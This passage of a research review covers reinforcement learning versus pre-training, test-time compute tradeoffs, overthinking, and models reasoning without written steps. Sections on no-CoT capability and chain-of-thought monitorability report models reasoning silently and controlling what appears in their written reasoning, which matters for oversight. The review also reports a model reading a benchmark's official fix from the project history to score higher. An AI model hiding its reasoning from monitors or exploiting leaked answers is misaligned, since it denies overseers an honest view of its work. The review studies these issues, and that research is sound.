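When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill to it, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems were in that setting. With about 1% or more, the skill transferred, including to problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points. Before reinforcement learning, the model had never seen a long problem in the second setting. It needed to know only the basic vocabulary and single steps, which it could then combine as it had learned to in the first setting.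 Its correct solutions to shorter problems mostly copied structures from the first setting, but more of its correct solutions to longer problems had new structures.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue think these results reconcile the two sides. Yue and colleagues mostly tested school and competition mathematics and ordinary programming, which pre-training covers heavily, so their models resemble the 100-million-parameter model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. The gains in ProRL and in Sun and colleagues' work came on puzzles that are rare in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues' counts fit this explanation, since ProRL gained four times as many questions outside mathematics as in it. The exposure experiment also fits Gandhi and colleagues' finding that Llama benefited from reinforcement learning only after it had been trained on examples of backtracking.

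The reconciliation does not explain why ProRL lost more questions than it gained, both in mathematics and in other subjects, where coverage should have been thinner. The account by Chen, Zheng and colleagues is more useful on this point.

Experiments on small models trained on synthetic data also have limits. Before reinforcement learning, these models were trained only on worked problems of a single type, so they were better prepared for it than most base models are. A problem with 20 operations requires the same arithmetic as one with 10, only more of it, so solving it is little evidence that reward could lead a model to an unfamiliar method of proof. The 1% threshold probably depends on model size, the amount of data and how similar the two settings are. If the 1% is measured in tokens, it was still 100 million tokens here. Nobody can yet determine which problems a large model's training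 covers, so it is easy to claim afterwards that a success lay near the edge of competence and a failure did not. The same researchers also tested two changes to their recipe. Rewarding correct steps as well as the answer raised pass@1 on the longest problems by 4 to 5 points, and adding a stage of mid-training before reinforcement learning also helped.

### How the amount of pre-training changes the result

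Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied the content of their models' training data but kept the amount fixed. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the amount. They studied chess, where a program can check every move exactly and records of human games are plentiful.

They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in online chess games. Then they fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, which serves as a chain of thought. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles with a single best move at each turn, rewarding the model only if it found all of them. For four of the model sizes, they started reinforcement learning from many different points in pre-training.

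The results for pass@1 follow a simple formula:

R = f(L) + g · log₁₀(C / C₀)

where R is the share of puzzles solved, L the prediction error at the end of pre-training, C the computation spent on reinforcement learning and C₀ a fixed reference amount. The term f(L) is higher for models that predict human moves better. The slope g, the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, grows with the number of pre-training tokens. So a better pre-trained model ended higher and also learned faster from reward. With little reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between L and the final score was −0.93, and with a great deal it was −0.99. Reward training thus did not even out the differences that pre-training had left.

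Reinforcement learning improved results far less when the models had 16 attempts per puzzle. Pass@16 rose for the smallest of the four models, with 20 million parameters, but stayed nearly flat for the larger ones. Using the same computation for more pre-training often raised it more than reinforcement learning did. The pattern resembles the one Yue and colleagues found, but in chess the researchers could look at what happened to each move.

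They first tested whether reinforcement learning had simply raised the old probabilities to a power, as Karan and Du's sampler does. On average, training had sharpened the probabilities, but the power varied a great deal between positions and the fit was only moderate. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it lifted some correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but in other positions it strengthened wrong moves that were already likely. These gains and losses can cancel out in pass@16.

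Shen and colleagues use the term "tail discovery" for making improbable moves more likely, but their threshold for "improbable" is generous. A move with a probability of 4% would appear at least once in 128 attempts more than 99% of the time, so by the standard of Yue and colleagues, many of these moves were already within the earlier model's reach. The written lines of play also became broader but not deeper, and the models still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves.

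To see whether chess was a special case, they pre-trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text and applied reinforcement learning to 14 checkpoints from pre-training. Checkpoints with lower prediction error again performed better after reinforcement learning, and those pre-trained for longer improved faster. This supports the formula, but they measured only pass@1 in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning added any new ability.

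### What "new" could mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using "new" in different senses. In the strictest sense, an ability is new only if the base model had no chance of showing it. Since a language model gives every finite text some probability, no training adds a new ability in this sense, and even GPT-2 had some chance of writing a proof of any provable theorem. The claim that reinforcement learning stays within the base model's distribution is then true of distillation as well. In practice, sampling software often discards the least probable tokens, as it did in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Some solutions therefore had zero probability in those experiments, but this was due to the sampling setting, not the model's weights.

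It is more useful to ask whether a model can reach a solution within a realistic number of samples. The answer depends on that number, and what counts as realistic depends partly on whether a reliable checker is available. If a model fails n times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is 1.2% for 256 attempts and about 0.02% for 16,384. By this definition, reinforcement learning has added abilities, since the Manufactoria model went from no success to near-perfect scores and ProRL's model solved 48 questions that its starting model had failed to solve. Reinforcement learning has also removed abilities, usually more than it added.

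A solution could also count as new if it combines familiar steps that the model had never put together, even if the base model may have found it eventually. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked the structure of a model's solutions to Countdown, the game that Gandhi and colleagues used. After reinforcement learning, the model handled more numbers than it had trained on and used arrangements of operations absent from its training, though some lopsided arrangements stayed hard. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. Training on pairs also helped with chains of three, where accuracy was 69% instead of 40% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 78% instead of 58% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

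Reinforcement learning seems good at extending a way of combining steps that the model has begun to use, but much less dependable at starting one. In *Select and Improve* (2026), it extended a model's skill to chains of three to five parts only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those two-part chains, the model made no progress, even though it could do each part separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with other work in which reward did teach models to combine separate skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills were often right more than 69% of the time on each, but mostly failed on problems that needed both. Their accuracy stayed close to zero on problems that called for an unfamiliar strategy.

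## How far test-time computation can replace training computation

Test-time computation can only partly replace training computation. With enough of it, a weak model can match a strong one on some problems, but mostly on those the weak model already solves occasionally. The tradeoff also gets worse the more people use the model, because the extra test-time computation is repeated for every query.

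### An exchange rate for language models

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made the first detailed measurement of how much test-time computation can replace training computation in language models. Earlier researchers had studied the board game Hex, or had mostly assumed that the correct answers were known. Snell and colleagues tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 competition problems from MATH and compared two ways of using computation to answer them.

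One method was search guided by a second model, called a process reward model, which was trained to estimate after each step how likely a solution was to end correctly. Best-of-N sampling uses this model only to score finished solutions. Beam search samples several first steps, keeps the highest-scoring ones, samples continuations of those, and repeats. Lookahead search works like beam search but generates a few steps ahead before scoring each step.

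The other method was revision. Prompting a model to correct itself had worked poorly on reasoning problems, so they fine-tuned PaLM 2-S* on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. The fine-tuned model still turned about 38% of its right answers back into wrong ones, so they had it write a series of revisions and chose among them by vote or with a scorer. Both methods needed additional training before additional test-time computation helped much.

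The best method depended on how hard a problem was for the model, measured by its success rate over 2,048 attempts. Beam search helped on moderately hard problems, but on easy ones it did worse as its budget grew, because it found solutions that exploited the scorer's errors, such as ones that ended in repetitive, empty steps. Revising one answer many times worked best on easy problems, while a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked best on harder ones. No search method made much progress on the hardest fifth of problems. Choosing the method by difficulty roughly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, not counting the 2,048 attempts used to measure difficulty.

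They then compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters, was trained on the same amount of data and answered each problem once. The small model took much less computation to train, and they let it use the difference to answer problems. How much extra computation it got per answer depended on R, the number of tokens the larger model generates over its lifetime divided by the number in its pre-training data. When R was 0.16, 0.79 and 22, the small model could generate about 258, 63 and 16 times as many tokens per answer as the larger one, respectively.

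On easy and medium problems, the small model with its extra computation usually did better. On the hardest problems, the larger model usually did better, and a high R also favoured it. The comparison helped the small model, because the larger one had no scorer and only one attempt, and the calculation left out the computation used to train the scorer and the reviser. The evidence for the larger model's advantage on hard problems is therefore stronger than the evidence for the small model's advantage on easy ones.

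More recent results seem to favour test-time computation more strongly. According to *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters can outperform one with 405 billion on MATH-500 if it uses the right search method and a reward model. But models that small can already solve most MATH-500 problems if given enough attempts. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 attempts per problem by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. About 27% of single attempts were correct, but the model solved 88% of the problems at least once. A good reward model therefore has correct answers to choose from on most of these problems, but it would not on a harder test.

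### How the exchange depends on use

The allowance follows from the estimates of 6 operations per parameter for each training token and 2 for each token of an answer. Suppose two models with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters each train on a trillion tokens, and the larger one writes 1,000 tokens per answer. Over Q answers, the larger model uses

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² + 2 × 10¹⁰ × 1,000 × Q = 6 × 10²² + 2 × 10¹³ × Q

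operations. If the small model writes x times as many tokens per answer, it uses

6 × 10⁹ × 10¹² + 2 × 10⁹ × 1,000 × x × Q = 6 × 10²¹ + 2 × 10¹² × x × Q

Setting the two totals equal gives

x = 10 + 2.7 × 10¹⁰ / Q

The 10 reflects the small model's lower cost per token. The second term is the computation saved in training, spread over all the answers.

| Answers over the model's lifetime | Tokens per answer, relative to the larger model | Tokens per answer |
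|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 27,010 | 27 million |
| 1 billion | 37 | 37,000 |
| 10 billion | 12.7 | 12,700 |
| 100 billion | 10.3 | 10,270 |

Snell and colleagues give the general formula x = M + 3(M − 1)/R, where the larger model has M times as many parameters as the smaller one.

The chance of solving a problem differs greatly between these allowances. Suppose the small model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, and each attempt takes 1,000 tokens. It would have a 53% chance of solving the problem at least once in 37 attempts, but only an 18% chance in 10. With 27,010 attempts, it would probably solve even a problem that it gets right once in 10,000 tries. Replacing training with test-time computation therefore makes most sense for a model that will work on relatively few, valuable problems. If a model serves a great many users, the computation saved by training it less soon becomes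 negligible per answer. The figures apply best to separate attempts, because the formulas leave out the computation for attention, which would be substantial in a single chain of 37,000 tokens.

### Smaller models trained for longer

Snell and colleagues treated the models as fixed, but a developer who expects to sample many answers can also train a model with that in mind. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) worked out what size of model to train, how many tokens to train it on, and how many times to sample it.

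They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N and training tokens D. For a fixed amount of training computation, it recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. Training on more than that is called overtraining. Roberts and colleagues added a term for the number of samples k:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L is the average negative logarithm of pass@k, so a lower value means more problems solved. E is the error that remains however large the other quantities become, and the other letters are positive numbers fitted to results. The developer minimises L within two budgets, 6ND for training and 2Nk for answering.

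Halving the model's size lets it train on twice as many tokens and make twice as many attempts within the same budgets. The model-size term, the first after E, gets worse, while the terms for training tokens and attempts improve. Chinchilla's formula already balances the first two terms, so adding a benefit from more attempts makes the best model size smaller.

A second version of the law predicts pass@k directly and accounts for differences in problem difficulty, because models with the same average success rate can have very different pass@k over many attempts. Under both versions, the optimal model is much smaller and trained for much longer than under the Chinchilla scaling law.

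To test this, Roberts and colleagues overtrained 21 models and compared the best of them with the best models of standard proportions. All had the same compute budgets for training and answering. Within the answering budget, a model with 37 million parameters could make about 27 attempts, while a model with 901 million could make only one. The table gives pass@k in per cent, with the number of parameters in brackets.

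| Task | Overtrained model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9 (37M) | 27.3 (455M) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9 (37M) | 18.4 (901M) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6 (84M) | 5.8 (901M) |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 1.2 (37M) | 0.2 (611M) |
| SciQ after supervised fine-tuning | 66.8 (84M) | 57.6 (347M) |
| School science (ARC-Easy) after supervised fine-tuning | 8.2 (37M) | 3.4 (455M) |

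The advantage remained after fine-tuning on all three tasks tested. The recommended amount of overtraining fell somewhat, consistent with earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, but stayed well above Chinchilla's.

All these models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the forecasts for large models extrapolate the fitted curves far beyond that range. Because the scores are pass@k, a small model with 27 attempts can lose much of its lead when it must give one answer and nothing can identify the correct attempt. Both models in each comparison used the same amount of training computation, so the extra attempts replaced parameters rather than training. The small models needed more training data per parameter for their attempts to be useful.

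Developers already overtrain small models, mainly because they are cheaper to run. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, nearly 900 per parameter. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) gives a more extreme example, Qwen2-0.5B, which was trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for its size. It also points out that the supply of useful text limits how much developers can overtrain.

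Training can also make later sampling more effective. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studied a simple linear model in which the effects of training and sampling can both be calculated. As training continues in this model, the hardest problems become easier and each additional attempt helps more. The best split of a fixed compute budget therefore includes more training than a split calculated without this effect.

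Small models do less well when they use the additional computation for longer reasoning instead of more attempts. In *Scale or Reason?* (2025), larger models trained to answer directly outperformed smaller ones distilled to reason with the same amount of training computation. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter direct-answer model needed a fifth as much training computation as a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model to reach similar accuracy. On open-ended mathematics, where reasoning helps more, the advantage over a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model was smaller, a factor of 1.6.

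### Problems beyond a model's reach

Repeated attempts multiply a model's chance of success, so they help little when that chance is close to zero, as with the Pythia models that failed all 10,000 attempts at every programming problem. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, found a similar limit in a much better model. When they raised Qwen3-4B's attempts at each AIME 2025 problem from 1,024 to 13,312, it answered some further problems correctly, but a check of the reasoning with GPT-5 showed that these answers were guesses.

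Spreading about the same number of attempts over different temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems. A model may occasionally take the right approach at one temperature and never at another. On a problem about the zeros of a function, Qwen3-4B found the necessary step twice in 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and not once at 0.9. When its temperature was varied, the number of AIME 2025 problems it solved at least once matched that of a version given further reinforcement learning. Sampling at a single temperature can therefore understate what a model can do. But some problems remained unsolved at every temperature, and Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe think these probably require training.

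The limit is stricter for facts. If nothing in a model's weights or prompt bears on a stranger's birthday, no amount of reasoning can raise its chance of guessing the date above 1 in 365. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) makes this argument for arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from anything else. In its experiments, longer reasoning was also not an effective way to improve answers to factual questions. Looking a fact up would help, but the information would then come from outside the model.

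### Choosing the right attempt

Even if a model produces a right answer, that answer still has to be selected from among its attempts. Bay and Yearick show why a majority vote stops improving. As the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, so accuracy approaches the share of problems on which that answer is right. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500, that share was 45%, and the vote had nearly reached it after 64 attempts. The right answer appeared among the attempts for 88% of the problems.

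A vote can also get worse with more attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of giving the right answer and a 40% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. A vote over thousands of attempts will almost always pick the wrong one. If the errors are scattered across many different answers instead, a right answer that appears 30% of the time can easily win. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct solved only 20% of the problems on more than half of its attempts, so most of the vote's successes were on problems where the right answer won without a majority because the errors were scattered.

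A program that checks answers can do better, but only if it rarely accepts wrong ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when a model keeps trying until its program passes a set of tests. If each attempt is correct with probability p, and is wrong but passes anyway with probability f, then

accuracy of accepted answers = p / (p + f)

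assuming that every correct program passes. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. With p = 10% and f = 5%, two thirds of accepted answers are right, whatever the budget. A stronger model that gets 80% right on its first attempt will always be ahead.

They measured this on two sets of short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check which were correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones, and several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling. When faulty programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if the computation for extra attempts was ignored. This is because problems that take many attempts are usually hard, and the first program to pass on a hard problem is more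 likely to be wrong.

Proof checkers practically never accept a wrong proof, so this objection doesn't apply to formal mathematics. It applies to most other work, where the checker is a limited set of tests or another model's judgment. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a mathematical model to compare the two options and likewise concludes that adding test-time computation is more effective than adding training only if the scorer is good and the task fairly easy.

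### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Reasoning for longer within one attempt needs no checker, but additional steps can eventually make no difference, which is called saturation, or lower accuracy, which is called overthinking. In *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) worked out, for a very simple case, how training determines which of these happens.

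In their model, a prompt gives L examples of inputs and outputs that depend on D hidden numbers, and the task is to find those numbers. Pre-training on M such problems teaches a small attention network to improve an estimate once. At test time, the network writes down its new estimate, adds it to the prompt and repeats the same operation. After t steps, the remaining error is

w − ŵₜ = (I − A·S/α)ᵗ · w

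where w is the list of hidden numbers, ŵₜ the estimate, I the identity matrix, A the operation learned in pre-training, S a summary of the examples in the prompt, and α = L/D.

Each step thus multiplies the error by the same matrix. If the matrix shrinks errors in every direction, more steps always help. But pre-training on too few problems leaves A slightly wrong, and the matrix may then enlarge errors in some directions. Suppose each step halves the error in 99 directions and increases it by 10% in one. The average squared error falls from 1 to about 0.025 after four steps, because the error is shrinking in 99 of the 100 directions. After that, the growing error in the remaining direction raises the average, which reaches 0.45 by step 20 and is higher than at the start by step 25.

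Takanami and Pehlevan found that the variety of problems in pre-training, measured by τ = M/D, has to exceed a critical value τ_c to avoid this. Below τ_c, the best number of steps is proportional to 1/(τ_c − τ) as τ approaches τ_c, so halving the distance to τ_c doubles the number of useful steps. It also reduces the best achievable error by about 30%. Above τ_c, the error shrinks towards zero if the prompt has more examples than there are hidden numbers. If it has fewer, the error levels off because the prompt doesn't contain enough information. For example, with half as many examples as hidden numbers and unlimited pre-training, half of the original error remains however long the model continues.

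The same patterns appeared in small networks trained with ordinary softmax attention. These networks still solved only linear regression, and their steps were lists of numbers. The theory's model repeats a fixed operation, whereas a language model can detect a mistake and change its method. The theory explains how limited training can cause overthinking, but it can't predict how many steps a real model should take.

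Experiments with language models have found similar curves. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), researchers repeatedly prompted a reasoning model to think more. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, but fell to 70.3% at 15,980. Part of the decline may come from the method, since the model was forced to continue after it would normally have stopped. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that accuracy began to fall at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones.

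Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which longer reasoning would lower accuracy. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. It tended to try to use every number in the prompt. OpenAI's o3 was more stable across effort settings. Accuracy did not decline this way on standard arithmetic tests, so the result shows that overthinking is possible but not that it is common.

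Longer answers may also be less accurate for reasons other than their length. Gema and colleagues ranked several answers to the same question by length and found that longer ones were often less accurate, but a model may write more because its attempt is already going badly. On logic puzzles, o3-mini did better when they raised its effort setting, even though, among the answers it gave without any such setting, the longer ones were less often right.

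Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, avoided this problem by cutting the same chain of reasoning at many points and having the model answer 16 times at each. Across six open-weight models, 64.3% of the reasoning came after accuracy first reached its peak, and final accuracy was 9 points below that peak, although most later steps made no difference. On MATH-500, nearly 79% of the reasoning came after the peak but accuracy fell by less than 2 points, whereas on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell by 17. The researchers identified each peak afterwards, so a model could not have used these measurements to decide where to stop. Choosing peaks this way probably also overestimates the losses, because with 16 answers a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 12.5 points, and the best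 of many cut-off points will often look better than it is.

Users can set the reasoning effort of current models, and more effort usually helps. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of computer use, raising effort from low to high improved five of ten models and left four unchanged. The score of the tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it got stuck in repetitive loops and used up its 20 permitted steps.

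Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight recent models at different effort settings. On Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks in a command-line environment, GPT-5.6-sol solved five new tasks at extra-high effort but failed eight that it had solved at high effort. Such losses were common, but in repeated runs on another test they occurred about as often as expected by chance, so they are weak evidence of overthinking. There is clearer evidence of waste, because on tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

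Some of the benefit of high effort also came from finding answers online or in files. In SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software bugs, the project's history could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

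One strategy started at the lowest effort and raised it only after a check failed. It solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort, and cost less for most of the commercial models. The models could not reliably choose the right effort from a task's description alone, so the saving depended on having the check.

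## Whether better-trained models still need written reasoning

On many tasks, written steps never helped much. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought prompting helped a lot in mathematics and logic, and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, models did almost as well when they answered directly, unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

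Training can reduce the need for written steps even in mathematics and logic, because a network may learn to do in a single run what it previously had to write out. For example, a small network trained by He and colleagues learned to track long lists of permutations without writing anything, which the much larger Qwen3 models could not do. Ordinary training on large amounts of varied text now seems to be having a similar but less complete effect on the most capable models.

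### Measuring ability without written steps

A model's no-CoT capability is how hard a problem it can solve without writing any steps. To measure it, researchers have to stop the model from reasoning in text and put problems from different tests on one scale of difficulty.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports such a measurement in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, programming, knowledge and tool use. Prompts written for each benchmark and limits on the output format kept the models from reasoning before they answered. Some answers were a single token and others were much longer. Short answers give a cleaner measurement because a model can use the first part of a long answer as working for the rest.

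One of the two measures of difficulty that Redwood Research used was the average time people take to solve a question. This makes it possible to express a model's ability as a time horizon, usually the human solving time at which the model succeeds half the time. A common way to find the horizon is to fit a curve to the model's successes and failures, for example

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P(t) is the chance of solving a problem that takes people time t, h is the horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as problems get longer. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 6 minutes solves half of the 6-minute problems and 13% of the 40-minute ones. A model with a horizon of 40 minutes solves 87% of the 6-minute problems and half of the 40-minute ones.

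The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports its findings on how easily people and other models can follow what a model is doing. According to a Chinese news report on this work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best model tested earlier could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

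Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems are, and they don't mean that Astra does 40 minutes of human reasoning in one run. A student spends much of that time on false starts and writing. A model that recognises the right approach at once can skip most of this, and one that has met a similar problem in training can skip even more. The figures also come from mathematics alone. But the nearly sevenfold increase was large enough for others to notice independently. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who had run the filler-token experiments, wrote soon after Astra's release that it seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head".

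### What raises no-CoT capability

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without a written chain of thought as the perplexity of the base model falls, and that some changes to the architecture also improve this ability.

Perplexity, which Yue and colleagues used to compare solutions, here measures how well a base model predicts ordinary text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. The logarithm of perplexity is the average prediction error that pre-training reduces, so perplexity essentially measures how well pre-training went, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers use perplexity to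 compare their models.

Better text prediction probably helps a model calculate silently partly because writers often give results without their working. To predict the next token after "the determinant of this matrix is", a model has to work out the determinant in a single forward pass. Suppose that 10 tokens in a text of 1,000 are results like this, and that training raises the probability the model gives each of them from 1% to 50%. If nothing else changes, the average prediction error falls by 10 × ln(50) / 1,000, or about 0.039, and a perplexity of 4 falls to about 3.85. A large improvement in silent calculation can therefore produce only a small change in perplexity. Slightly better guesses about style or punctuation could have the same effect, so the link between perplexity and no-CoT capability has to be established by measurement.

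In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence from several sources and found a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without written steps. Lower perplexity may not be the cause, since models that predict text better also tend to be larger. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out that a model with more parameters does more computation per token, which gives it more opportunity to reason inside the network.

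OpenAI's 2026 study reports that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability, which is how well a model can control what appears in its chain of thought. For example, a highly controllable model can leave a particular topic out of its written reasoning when told to. Controllability is different from no-CoT capability, which is the ability to do a task without written reasoning, and a model could have a lot of one and little of the other.

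Perplexity also does not capture much of the progress that reasoning models make when they can write out their reasoning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same base-model perplexity, newer ones still scored higher, and scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Training after the base-model stage is the main candidate explanation for this part of the progress. Ivanov cautions that the figure may not hold for the leading commercial models.

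### Recurrent depth

An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once before it produces the next token. A network with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, feeds the output of a group of layers back into the same layers one or more times. It therefore does more operations in sequence without adding weights or generating text between passes.

The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka describes several models of this kind in a September 2026 essay on GPT-6 Astra. The first three rows of the table come from that essay. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an online analysis, names the third model and describes its use with 64 passes.

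| Model | Layers with their own weights | Passes | Layers applied per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Huginn | 8, of which 4 repeat | 32 | 132 |
| Huginn, longer setting | 8, of which 4 repeat | 64 | 260 |

Recurrent depth mainly saves the memory needed to store weights. Running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once. It also takes as much memory to store the values computed from the text so far, because the two passes produce different values and the network has to keep both sets.

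Looping fully counts as test-time computation when the number of passes can vary after training. Nanbeige always makes two passes, so for a user it is just a deeper network. With Huginn, the user can choose 8, 32 or 64 passes, or let the software stop when another pass barely changes the predicted next token. These extra passes add computation without adding text. Varying their number also loosens the theoretical limit on direct answers, because that limit comes from having a fixed number of layers.

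More passes help only if training has prepared the network for them. Huginn's developers picked the number of passes at random during training so the layers would learn to work with different amounts of computation. Nanbeige's developers found that training a looped network from scratch worked better than converting an ordinary one. They settled on two passes because more brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

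The benefit also depends on the task. Huginn's score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, stopped rising after about eight passes, while its scores on GSM8K and HumanEval kept improving with more passes. Raschka also cites experiments in which looping barely changed how much information a network could memorise but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics problems. This matches the finding that longer written reasoning does little to help models recall facts.

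Most of these comparisons give the looped network more computation, so they don't show whether looping is a good use of it. In one experiment that Raschka describes, researchers matched looped and ordinary networks for computation per token, number of parameters and memory. They estimated that the looped networks needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to reach the same prediction error. That reduction is useful, but much too small by itself to explain a sevenfold increase in no-CoT capability.

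### What is known about Astra

Shortly before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Raschka wrote, but Raschka thought it highly likely, partly because the technique had already worked well in research. In December 2026, draganover still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

In a statement that Raschka quotes, Pachocki put the depth of the computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka notes that this is compatible with either looping or more ordinary layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra makes three or four passes, assuming it has somewhat fewer distinct layers than GPT-4.

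The limit on depth is more informative than the number of passes. If Astra performs at most twice as many layers of computation per token as GPT-4, then depth has changed little over several generations of models. The increase in no-CoT capability would then have to come largely from what the weights have learned to do within that depth and how much they compute in parallel at each layer. This is an inference, because the time a person needs to solve a problem need not grow in proportion to the number of layers it requires. But it is consistent with OpenAI's finding about perplexity and with Raschka's opinion that better data and training methods contributed more to Astra than looping did.

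OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra's training only briefly. It states that the company's reasoning models still learn to reason through reinforcement learning, as o1 did, and can write a long chain of thought before they answer. So whatever its architecture, Astra is still a reasoning model in the usual sense, and looping would add computation before each token of its chain of thought rather than replace the chain.

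### Why long problems still need written steps

Models can now do more computation before they write anything, but still far less than they can over a long chain of thought. Even with 64 passes, Huginn applies only 260 layers before it produces a token. An ordinary 50-layer network exceeds that after writing six tokens, and over 100,000 tokens a result can pass through up to 5 million layers in succession. That figure overstates how many operations depend on one another, because much of a written chain is wording, repetition or independent work. Even so, the gap is too large for a few more passes or a few dozen more layers to close.

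*LongCoT*, a benchmark of 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic, includes problems that take tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning to solve. Each step is manageable by itself, but keeping track of many interdependent steps is hard, so a model that can do each step without writing it out still needs somewhere to keep the results.

Written tokens carry little information from one step to the next. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 holds at most 17 bits, while looping passes on thousands of numbers at once. One network that Raschka describes combines the two methods by feeding the last internal values from each run into the next, along with the written token. With a base model of 1 billion parameters, this shortened the written reasoning on MATH-500 without lowering accuracy. The shortening disappeared after instruction tuning, so the length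 of the written reasoning depended on training as well as architecture.

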